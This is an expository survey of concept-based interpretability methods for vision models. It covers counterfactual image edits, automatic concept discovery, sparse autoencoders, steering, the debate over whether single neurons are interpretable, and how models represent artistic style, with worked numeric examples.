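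To edit a photograph, C-VCE compresses it to $z_0$, adds some noise and removes the noise again with the chosen concept switched on or off. At every step, it marks the places that most affect the concept's probability with a mask $B$, which is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The noise estimate is

$$\hat{\epsilon}=B\odot\epsilon_{\text{edit}}+(1-B)\odot\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

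where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Inside the mask, the model follows $\epsilon_{\text{edit}}$, its prediction for the new concept values. The fraction is the noise that separates the current mixture from the original picture, so removing it elsewhere pulls those areas back towards the original.

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, a diffusion method guided by a separate classifier, by adding smiles to photographs of celebrities. They used another classifier to check whether the edits succeeded.

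| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Average pixel difference from the original | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Image-quality distance, sFID (lower is better) | 11.65 | 11.42 |
| Face detector failed | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| Identity preserved | 95.1% | 94.5% |

C-VCE made smaller changes and avoided the glowing teeth that L-DVCE sometimes produced, but slightly fewer of its edits succeeded. The difference in image quality was small, and the researchers did not test the explanations on people. The experiment is also weak evidence of what the classifier relies on, because adding a smile and checking for the prediction "smiling" mainly tests whether the edit worked. A more informative experiment would add a smile and check a different prediction, such as age.

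Edits may also follow correlations in the training data. When Oueslati and colleagues changed a woman's photograph towards "male", C-VCE removed her make-up but kept her long hair. When they tried to add beards to women, the prediction changed in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE, which pasted on unnatural facial hair. They see C-VCE's limited edits as an advantage because the pictures stay plausible. For explaining a classifier, the limits are a drawback, since unusual combinations are often the best way to separate two correlated cues.

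### When to trust an attribution or an edit

The accuracy of an attribution depends on its concept vector. If the vector for stripes also partly encodes grass, the method will credit stripes with some of the grass's effect. A concept map can reveal this problem if it highlights the grass, but not if the unwanted feature is on the animal itself.

Running the classifier from the first layer on an edited picture doesn't require a concept vector. If an edit that removes a zebra's stripes lowers the zebra probability from 0.95 to 0.30, the drop directly shows how the classifier responds to the new picture. Attributing the drop to the stripes requires further evidence that the edit didn't change the mane, body shape or background. It therefore helps to compare the two pictures closely and to make a control edit of similar size that leaves the stripes in place.

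The drop in the zebra probability after an edit may also differ from the attribution to stripes. Integrated gradients measure a contribution relative to a baseline, which may be a black image or an activation of zeros, while the edit replaces the stripes with something specific, such as a plain brown coat. The brown coat may itself be evidence for "horse", which lowers the zebra probability further.

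An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged is harder to interpret. The classifier may not use the concept, the image may contain enough other evidence for the class, or the generator may not have made the change, as with C-VCE's beards.

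## Finding concepts without labelled examples

All these attributions and edits start from a concept that somebody thought of. An analyst who tests whether a face classifier depends on smiles, beards and glasses will not discover that it also depends on a timestamp in the corner. A longer list of candidate words helps only with properties on the list. Other methods search a model's activations for patterns that recur across many pictures, then measure how much each pattern matters. The groups of image patches or directions they produce have no names, so somebody still has to work out what these represent.

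### Grouping patches of images

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) automated the collection of concept images. Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), needs only a trained classifier and some pictures of one class. They applied it to Inception-V3 and 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 pictures per class.

ACE first cuts each picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, because large patches tend to contain whole objects or parts and small ones tend to contain textures. This gives 145 patches per picture, or 7,250 per class. ACE then enlarges each patch to the classifier's input size, fills the surroundings with grey, and records the activation at a late layer.

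Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the patches into 25 groups with similar activations. ACE keeps the 40 patches closest to the centre of each group and discards groups that are very small or come from only a few pictures. For police vans, this removes grass that appears in one photograph but keeps asphalt, which appears in nearly all of them. Finally, ACE uses each remaining group as the positive examples for a CAV and calculates its TCAV score for the class.

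Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether people saw anything in common among the patches. About 30 participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. But people who agree that patches belong together can still disagree about what the concept is. When participants described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

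According to the scores, the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Few analysts would have thought to test jerseys. The researchers found them in 48 of the 50 training pictures of basketballs they inspected. To check whether such patches were enough for a prediction, they pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, and pieces of jersey seemed to be enough for "basketball". This is stronger evidence than the TCAV score, which could have been high merely because jerseys were correlated with something else.

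In another test, the researchers removed the five highest-scoring concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of those pictures. This is less surprising, since the five concepts may cover most of the object.

ACE can split one concept into several. For example, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. It also can't find concepts that don't fit in a patch, such as a pose or the arrangement of a whole scene. Because it searches only pictures of the class, it will probably miss concepts that count as evidence against the class because they are absent from those pictures, such as neckties for "blond".

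### Splitting activations into parts

Clustering puts each patch in one group, even if the patch shows both stripes and grass. Matrix factorisation instead describes each activation as a mixture. In the notation of Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, the activations of $n$ images form the rows of a matrix $A$, and the method looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

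$$A\approx UV^{\top},\qquad \min_{U,V}\;\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of $UV^{\top}$. Each column of $V$ is a direction in the layer's activations, and each row of $U$ gives how much of each direction is in one image. The analyst chooses how many directions to look for.

Suppose a layer outputs three numbers and we record the activations of four pictures:

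| Picture | Activation | Amount of direction 1 | Amount of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a zebra's flank | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crossing | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Meadow | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra in a meadow | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

With two directions, the factorisation is exact:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&1&3\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

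Direction 1 is (2, 1, 0) and direction 2 is (0, 1, 3). The zebra in the meadow is twice direction 1 plus direction 2. We gave the method no labels for stripes or grass, so the directions come without names. From the pictures, we might call direction 1 "striped", but "black and white" or "strong contrast" would fit as well. To choose between these names, we would need more pictures, such as a red and yellow striped awning and a chessboard. Whatever we call it, direction 1 can replace a CAV in a sensitivity test once it is scaled to length 1.

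The equation also has other exact solutions. We could replace direction 1 with (2, 2, 3), a blend of the two directions. The zebra's flank would then be twice the blend minus twice direction 2, which again gives (4, 2, 0). CRAFT, a factorisation method from 2023, avoids such subtractions by requiring every number in $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. In this example, only the original pair of directions then works, though their order and lengths can change. Real activations rarely determine the directions this uniquely, so changing the number of directions or the starting point can change the concepts found.

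### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that performs a similar decomposition with many more directions, while using only a few for each image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested several versions. The simplest turns an activation $a$ into a list of amounts $z$ and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{a}$:

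$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{a}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L=\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many or large amounts. For the zebra in the meadow, with the two directions above and offsets of zero, using both directions gives a perfect copy and a penalty of $3\lambda$. Using only direction 1 gives the copy (4, 2, 0), a squared error of 10 and a penalty of $2\lambda$. The SAE would therefore drop the meadow only if $\lambda$ were above 10. Another version, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

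Unlike the factorisation, a trained SAE can decompose a new image in one step, because it has learned to compute the amount of each direction. It also usually has many more directions. For DINOv2, whose layers output 1,536 numbers for the whole image, Olson and colleagues trained SAEs with 12,288 directions per layer.

To test whether the SAE kept the information that matters for recognition, they trained two linear classifiers for each model on ImageNet photographs, one using the model's final activations and the other using the amounts from an SAE. They then tested both classifiers on other kinds of pictures of the same objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the original activations and then with the SAE.

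| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Unusually hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

On images other than ordinary ImageNet photographs, SAEs raised accuracy in five of twelve comparisons and lowered it in seven, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. Accuracy fell for paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions with all three models, by almost nine percentage points for DINOv2. An SAE trained on photographs may have few directions for the distinctive features of artworks, but that would not explain why accuracy on sketches rose slightly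 with DINOv2.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the directions match categories that people already use. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so several classes fall under "whale". For each direction, the researchers found the smallest WordNet category containing all the classes that activate it, then calculated what share of the classes in that category activate the direction. A share of 1 means that the direction responds to every class in the category.

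Across DINOv2's 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 SAE directions had a share above 0.99, compared with six of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original numbers in the activations. A direction that responds to a single class automatically gets a share of 1, so the clearest evidence is the 90 directions at layer 36 that covered several classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, or warships. These are a tiny fraction of the total, but the test could only detect groups of related nouns, so it was bound to miss most useful concepts, such as stripes and snow.

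### Why two pictures look similar to a model

Roberts and colleagues used SAE directions to explain a different output, the similarity between two images' activations. They multiplied a direction by its amount in one image, subtracted the result from that image's activations, and measured how far the similarity fell. They then repeated this for the other image and added the two changes.

The four pictures above illustrate half of the calculation. The cosine similarity between the picture of the zebra in the meadow and the picture of the zebra's flank is 0.84. Removing direction 1 from the first picture lowers the similarity to 0.14, so the shared stripes account for most of it. Removing direction 2 instead raises it to 1, because the meadow was the only difference between the two pictures.

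For a controlled test, the researchers made collages of four small pictures, so that they knew which concepts each image contained. They used six image models, including DINOv2 and ResNet50. When two collages shared a concept and the researchers removed it from one, the cosine similarity between the two fell in 91% to 95% of pairs, depending on how much else differed. Subtracting a direction also left activations closer to those of ordinary collages than blurring or covering part of the picture did. For DINOv2, the altered activations averaged 0.65 on a measure of how unusual they were with subtraction, compared with 1.06 with heavy blurring, the best of the alternatives. This is an advantage over masking, which can change a model's output just by making the picture look strange.

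They also used linear regression to predict the similarity of 3,000 pairs of images from the changes for 1,500 concepts. The regression explained over 87% of the variation in pairs not used to fit it. The changes therefore contain most of the information in the similarity score, but they were calculated from that score. The result is little evidence of whether a person would understand the 1,500 concepts.

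### From a direction to a name

Researchers usually interpret a discovered direction by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. These images often share several properties, as with the zebra and the pedestrian crossing. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an image generator to show how an image changes as the amount of a concept varies.

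Their system, VisCoIN, starts with a trained classifier and a trained generator and leaves both fixed. A small network turns the classifier's internal activations into concept amounts $\Phi(x)$, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. A further module $\Omega$, the concept translator, converts the amounts into the generator's input, so that the generator $G$ can rebuild the picture:

$$\tilde{x}=G(\Omega(\Phi(x)))$$

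Training penalises differences between $\tilde{x}$ and the original image, both pixel by pixel and in general appearance, and differences in the original classifier's responses to the two. Other penalties encourage the use of few, distinct concepts, and one trains the new prediction to match the classifier's.

The user examines a concept by raising or lowering its amount and comparing the resulting pictures. In one example, a bird's head becomes more or less yellow, which is far easier to recognise than the repetitive patterns produced by activation maximisation. A person still has to name the concept, in this case "yellow-coloured head". As with StylEx, the generator may also change other features that the viewer overlooks. The concepts are learned by the new predictor, so they explain the original classifier only as far as the two networks agree.

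In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues try to explain SAE directions without human help, which they describe as an open challenge. They give a vision-language model an empty image, strengthen one SAE direction in its image encoder and prompt the language model for an explanation.

### What practitioners did with the directions

A direction can be useful for changing a model's output even if its name is imperfect. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed chosen SAE directions in CLIP and improved its results on three tasks, including separating birds from their backgrounds and resisting misleading text written on a picture. Suppression worked best in the middle layers.

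In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use this kind of steering to investigate CLIP's mistakes. Seven had never used steering before. A web tool listed SAE directions, each with example pictures, a short text description and an attribution (the direction's amount multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that amount). In the first phase of each task, participants could only inspect this list. In the second, they could set any direction's amount to between zero and twice its original value and rerun the prediction.

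In one task, words written on the pictures had misled CLIP. In the other, replacing a man with a woman had shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both problems, though only seven recognised the first. Most did so by suppressing suspicious directions. One participant suppressed directions for text and then strengthened those for bananas, which cut the probability of "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raised "banana" to 80%.

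The participant who did not recognise the text problem still fixed it after four attempts at adjusting directions. This suggests that steering can help people find a cause they had not guessed, but also that they can correct a prediction without understanding it. Four participants found the text descriptions confusing, while seven valued the example pictures, so the automatic names seem to be the weaker part of the tool.

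Six participants based their trust on how the model responded to steering, which is a better basis than a plausible description. However, everyone had already inspected the same pictures before they tried steering, so familiarity may explain part of the change. Both problems were easy to see, and Labarta and colleagues warn against expecting the same success with subtler ones. Three participants worried that changing one direction would affect others, and three pointed out that fixing one picture does not show that the fix works for the rest.

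### Single neurons or directions

SAEs became popular because single neurons looked hard to interpret. A neuron is one unit of a network and contributes one number to an activation. In the zebra example, the second number rises for both stripes and meadows. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If this is right, researchers have to recover the directions before they can make sense of the neurons.

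In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence. The essay covers image and language models, and its findings about each should be kept separate. The image model is InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, the network in which Kim and colleagues tested the link between stripes and zebras. It contains the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now attributes both responses to a V shape that cats and cars share.

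Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the new network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is direct evidence that an image model can have interpretable neurons. But retraining the original architecture still produced late layers that were hard to interpret, so the result does not apply to the GoogLeNet used in the earlier concept tests, let alone to CLIP or DINOv2.

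Cammarata also estimates in the essay that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job if one counts positive and negative activations separately, but notes that the number depends on how strictly one defines a single job. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

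Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also concerns language models. It examines both which inputs activate a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

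In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University doubts the broader conclusion and considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 language models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, which makes a complete explanation of any one prediction longer even if each neuron is clear.

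Olson and colleagues found that none of DINOv2's original numbers matched a WordNet category. This may not count against neurons in image models, because they tested the numbers that each layer outputs for the whole picture, whereas the language-model studies examined units inside the layers. Concept tests can use either neurons or learned directions, since a single neuron is itself a direction with one nonzero entry. A fairer comparison would switch off neurons and learned directions in the same image model, match the size of the two interventions, and check which affects the output more selectively.

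## Artistic style in model representations

An artistic style usually extends across a whole picture, whereas stripes and wheels occupy a definite part that an analyst can crop to, blur or outline. Impressionist brushwork, for example, covers sky and water alike, and it comes with a palette and a way of arranging the scene. Many Impressionist paintings also show gardens and parks, so a CAV fitted to examples of the style may point partly towards foliage.

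### Co-activation between channels

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, described style by which channels of an image classifier are active together. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large if two channels are strongly active at the same positions, such as one for yellow and one for short curved strokes. Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions. Channel 1 has the activations (1, 0, 1) and channel 2 has (1, 0, 0). Then $G_{11}=1+0+1=2$, $G_{12}=1+0+0=1$ and $G_{22}=1$:

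$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the first two positions gives (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which have the same Gram matrix. The matrix records which features occur together but not where. This works for brushwork but loses composition, which is also part of a painter's style.

To render a photograph in the style of a painting, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to minimise

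$$L=\alpha L_{\text{content}}+\beta L_{\text{style}}$$

The content term compares the new picture's activations with the photograph's at one layer, position by position. The style term compares the new picture's Gram matrices with the painting's at five layers. They used this method to render a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They call content and style separable because each can be varied while the other stays recognisable, but concede that the two "cannot be completely disentangled". Usually no picture satisfies both terms exactly, and a strong emphasis on style leaves little of the photograph.

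Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that matching Gram matrices amounts to matching two distributions of activations, with the difference between them measured using products of pairs of channels. The method therefore treats a painting as an unordered collection of small regions.

### What a single direction can miss

A CAV assigns a weighted sum to each activation, while a Gram matrix contains products of activations. A weighted sum cannot reproduce a product in general. Compare the picture above, in which channel 2 is active only where channel 1 is, with one in which the channels are active at different positions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The second picture's Gram matrix is

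$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose these are two styles, and the examples of each include every arrangement of the positions equally often. Channel 1 then averages 2/3 at every position in both sets, and channel 2 averages 1/3. The difference of averages is zero, so no flat boundary can separate all examples of one style from all examples of the other. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) notes a related mismatch, in which reversing the sign of every activation leaves the Gram matrix unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum.

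A unit in a later layer can solve the problem by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$ from the two channels, which gives 1 where both are active and 0 elsewhere. Summed over positions, its output is 1 for the first style and 0 for the second, so one direction at that layer separates the two styles perfectly.

Some parts of style, such as colour, are encoded nearly linearly. In *StyleComposer*, Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied Flux, a diffusion model whose compressed pictures have 16 numbers at each position. They encoded 512 plain-coloured images and found three directions that explained 97% of the variance between them. When they changed the colours of five scenes, 93% of the resulting change in the encodings lay within those three directions. An even spread over all 16 dimensions would have put 19% there.

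In Flux's attention layers, each position receives a mixture of vectors called values, weighted according to other vectors called keys. Adding a reference painting's keys and values to these layers gave a new picture the painting's brushwork. Shuffling the keys so that they no longer matched their values removed almost all of the texture but kept most of the colour. A single vector for "Impressionist" may therefore capture the palette better than the brushwork.

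### Subject matter and individual painters

In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) tested whether the image generator Stable Diffusion XL keeps style and subject apart. They generated pictures from 16,000 prompts, such as "a painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style", and mapped where each word influenced the picture. They then subtracted the overlap between the subject's map and the style's map from the typical overlap between other pairs of words. A positive result means that the regions influenced by subject and style overlap less than is typical for other word pairs.

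The average was 0.35 for Dürer and 0.12 for van Gogh. Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average, −0.07. In one picture, the word "Rembrandt" influenced the clothes the model put on a cow. A picture of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, also included a female figure.

These examples show that naming a style can add subject matter to an image, but the overlap measure is harder to interpret. A style should affect the giraffe as well as its background, so a model that applied Cubism to the whole image would have more overlap than one that put an ordinary giraffe in front of a Cubist background.

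A classifier can also identify a painting's style correctly by recognizing the painter. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, tested this with 320 paintings from four movements, ten by each of 32 artists. Ashton assigned each painting the most common movement among the five paintings with the closest CLIP vectors. This method was right for 87% of paintings when the comparison set included other works by the same artist and for 77% when it did not. Accuracy fell from 71% to 51% for Surrealism, but only from 94% to 90% for Impressionism.

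In one striking case, the same procedure identified 90% of Arshile Gorky's paintings as his, but when his other works were excluded, it classified only 20% as Abstract Expressionist. Three other image encoders showed the same general pattern. The sample has only eight artists per movement, but the test is easy to repeat. An analyst who fits a vector for a movement should check it on painters outside the probe set.

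### How vision-language models name a style

*Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary et al., 2026) examined what two open vision-language models, Qwen3 and LLaVA-1.5, use to predict style. It used two sets of 2,500 artworks and one of 1,500 photographs of buildings, each covering five styles. On the set of earlier paintings, which ranged from the Northern Renaissance to Realism, Qwen3's labels matched WikiArt's 71% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5's matched 39% of the time.

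Concepts found from whole paintings tended to be unhelpful because they grouped paintings of the same style. The researchers therefore cut each painting into a 4 by 4 grid of patches and asked the model to name the style of each patch. They recorded its activation as it began to answer and factorised the activations into 128 directions. The directions could contain negative numbers, but the amount of each direction had to be zero or positive. For one scene that the model classified as Northern Renaissance, the method listed dense crosshatching in a black-and-white engraving, distressed figures among monsters, and surreal landscapes.

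A linear classifier could predict the model's answer for a patch from the concept amounts with up to 95% accuracy. This shows only that the concepts contain the answer, so the researchers also intervened in two ways:

- **Blurring patches:** They blurred the four patches most strongly associated with the predicted style. This lowered the probability of the correct style more than blurring four random patches did, and the difference was significant in almost all cases. Patches with strong concepts may also contain more detail than random ones, which could explain part of the difference.
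- **Removing directions:** They subtracted a concept's direction from the activation of a single patch and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. Concepts with larger weights for a style in the linear classifier tended to lower that style's probability more, with a rank correlation of −0.71.

Six art historians on the research team then judged the concepts. In the first study, they rated how well 24 patches for each concept belonged together, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 128 concepts, 93 (73%) scored at least 3, which the researchers counted as coherent. But a 3 meant only "some shared elements", and 60 concepts (47%) scored 4 or 5.

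In the second study, the historians saw 50 artworks, each with three concepts. Some concepts were among those most associated with the artwork and others were random, and the historians did not know which were which.

| Historians' judgement | Associated concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Not reflected in the artwork | 17% | 70% |
| Not relevant to the model's predicted style | 29% | over 90% |
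| Not relevant to the historians' own predicted style | 33% | over 90% |

By these figures, 71% of the 75 associated concepts were at least somewhat relevant to the model's prediction. The paper's conclusion gives 73%, which does not match its counts. The historians agreed only moderately about the style of each artwork, so full agreement with the model was unlikely. The method also chose concepts for a whole painting from those that usually accompany similar paintings, and some of them were not in the picture.

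The disagreements fell into two main groups. In the first, the model used one concept for several purposes. For example, a concept made up mostly of Gustave Doré's black-and-white illustrations helped the model correctly classify a colour painting by Dante Gabriel Rossetti as Romanticism. The historians saw the connection only when they considered this concept alongside the others. The concept also contributed to the model wrongly classifying a Northern Renaissance painting as Baroque.

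In the second group, the model relied too heavily on subject matter. It associated trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. This association may help predict labels in a collection where many Romantic paintings show forests, but it would be of little use for identifying a Romantic portrait.

### Building a style from an artist's work

In *LouvreSAE*, Panda, Fein and colleagues (2025) define a style as whatever stays the same in a model's representation of an artist's works as the subject changes. To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP vectors of 5.15 million images. Just over half came from art collections, but only 81,444 came from WikiArt. The version they chose has 20,480 directions, uses about 32 of them per image and explains 73% of the variance in the CLIP vectors.

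A style profile includes every direction that is active in at least 60% of an artist's reference pictures. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount of direction $j$ in picture $i$, and $n_j$ is the number of pictures in which it is active, the profile's entry is

$$V_j=\frac{S}{n_j}\sum_i z_{ij}$$

where $S$ sets the strength and is normally 5. Suppose thick brushwork is active in four of five pictures, with amounts of 1, 2, 2 and 3. Its average is 2, so its entry is 10. Boats that appear in two of the five pictures are left out, but if the artist had painted them in three, boats would count as part of the style. The reference pictures therefore need varied subjects, as a probe set for a style does.

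To transfer the style, Panda and colleagues convert the profile back into a CLIP vector, double it and add it to the vector of a photograph. Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that takes CLIP vectors as input, then produces the picture. The profile also works as a readable list of named concepts. Cézanne's profile, for example, has more thick brushwork than Renoir's.

The researchers compared LouvreSAE with three other style transfer methods, using 40 reference pictures to build each artist's profile. The first two measures below are differences in Gram matrices and in ordinary activations, so lower is better. The CLIP scores measure how well the result matches a text naming the artist or the photograph's subject, so higher is better.

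| Method | Gram style loss (× 10⁻⁵) | Content loss | CLIP style | CLIP content | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | 16.3 | 42.53 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 690 |
| InstantStyle | 2.48 | 22.94 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 78 |
| StyleShot | 3.74 | 29.17 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 60 |
| LouvreSAE | 1.73 | 35.04 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 35 |

LouvreSAE had the best style scores and was the fastest, but InstantStyle and StyleShot had lower content loss. The other methods use different image generators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the profile. A fairer test kept Kandinsky and replaced the sparse autoencoder with one trained without the additional art. The style loss rose to 2.18 and the CLIP style score fell to 0.21, so training on the additional art seems to help.

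A stricter definition of style, which required a direction to be active in 80% of the pictures, raised the style loss to 2.40, probably because the profile lost features that the artist used often but not always. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that profiles sometimes include subject matter, that they can miss variety within an artist's work, and that adding a fixed vector works poorly for some styles.

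Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different test in *D-Scope* to measure how much a style depends on one direction. For each of ten styles, they suppressed a single sparse-autoencoder direction while two diffusion models generated pictures. The average suppression score for the target style was 53.8% in one model and 44.0% in the other, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% for directions that did not match the style. The directions affect the output, but the styles often survived without them, and results varied widely between styles.

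### Style as a subspace

Concept algebra, which Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, gives a style several directions instead of one. It works on the score of a diffusion model. For a prompt $x$ and a noisy picture $y$, the score is

$$s[x](y)=\nabla_y\log p(y\mid x)$$

This gradient shows how to change each number in the noisy picture to make the picture more probable under the prompt. The denoiser's noise prediction is this gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level, so no extra training is needed.

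To find the directions for style, Wang and colleagues write prompts with one subject in many styles, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style". They subtract the score for one prompt from the scores for the others. The differences span a subspace, meaning the set of all their weighted combinations. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the edited score is

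$$s_{\text{edit}}=(I-P)\,s[x_{\text{orig}}]+P\,s[x_{\text{new}}]$$

Suppose the score has three numbers and style affects only the last two. If the original prompt gives (4, 1, 2) and the prompt for the new style gives (9, 3, −1), the edited score is (4, 3, −1), which keeps the first number because it represents the subject. The method recalculates the subspace for every noisy picture, whereas a CAV is fixed.

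Wang and colleagues prove that a modest number of prompts can be enough. If a style consists of independent choices with $L_1, L_2, \dots$ options, the subspace has at most $\sum_k(L_k-1)$ dimensions. Five palettes, four kinds of brushwork and three media give 60 combinations but at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 dimensions.

The proof assumes causal separability, meaning that style and subject each determine their own part of the picture and neither affects the other's part. Sex and species violate this assumption, since antlers distinguish male deer but not men. As expected, a direction calculated from a buck and a doe failed to turn a portrait of a nurse into a portrait of a man.

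Wang and colleagues tested 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the results on both. They preferred concept algebra 47.6% of the time, direct prompting 16.2%, and a method that adds the style's score without projecting it 16.4%. In the remaining 19.8%, they considered all the pictures bad. This is good evidence that concept algebra produces better combinations, but the projection may not be the only reason. Concept algebra also used the original prompt alone for the first fifth of the denoising steps, which helps to preserve the subject.

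### When style and content do not separate

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, applied concept algebra to dishes, treating regional cuisine as the style and the ingredient as the content. They projected the scores for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and checked whether prompts for the same cuisine formed a cluster. The silhouette score measures this from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and more distinct clusters.

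They then adjusted the projections to remove each ingredient's average and spread, and recalculated the score. If the subspace contained only cuisine, the score should change little. A large rise suggests that the ingredients also affected the projections.

| Prompts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| "Ingredient in region cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "Food in region cuisine made with ingredient" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
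| Bread changed to Japanese cuisine, with strongly regional foods | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Raw chicken, with cooking techniques as the style | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Separation failed for foods such as sushi, tacos and pasta, where the ingredient almost determines the cuisine. The edit from bread to Japanese cuisine produced sushi with a bread-like texture on top. For cooking techniques, the low score before and after adjustment suggests a different problem: the subspace barely distinguished the techniques even before adjustment. In some pictures, the food stayed much the same while the surroundings changed. For example, the model made a dish look Asian by adding chopsticks.

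Cuisine is a harder test than most painting styles because ingredients partly define a region's cooking, but the same difficulty arises with any painter who returns to one subject. Zeng and colleagues suspect that using a single prompt for each region made the problem worse, because the model's most typical dish then represented the whole cuisine. Changing only the prompts' wording nearly eliminated the gap between the two silhouette scores in their first comparison, so analysts can use that gap to choose prompts before they edit any images.

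## Concept directions inside image generators

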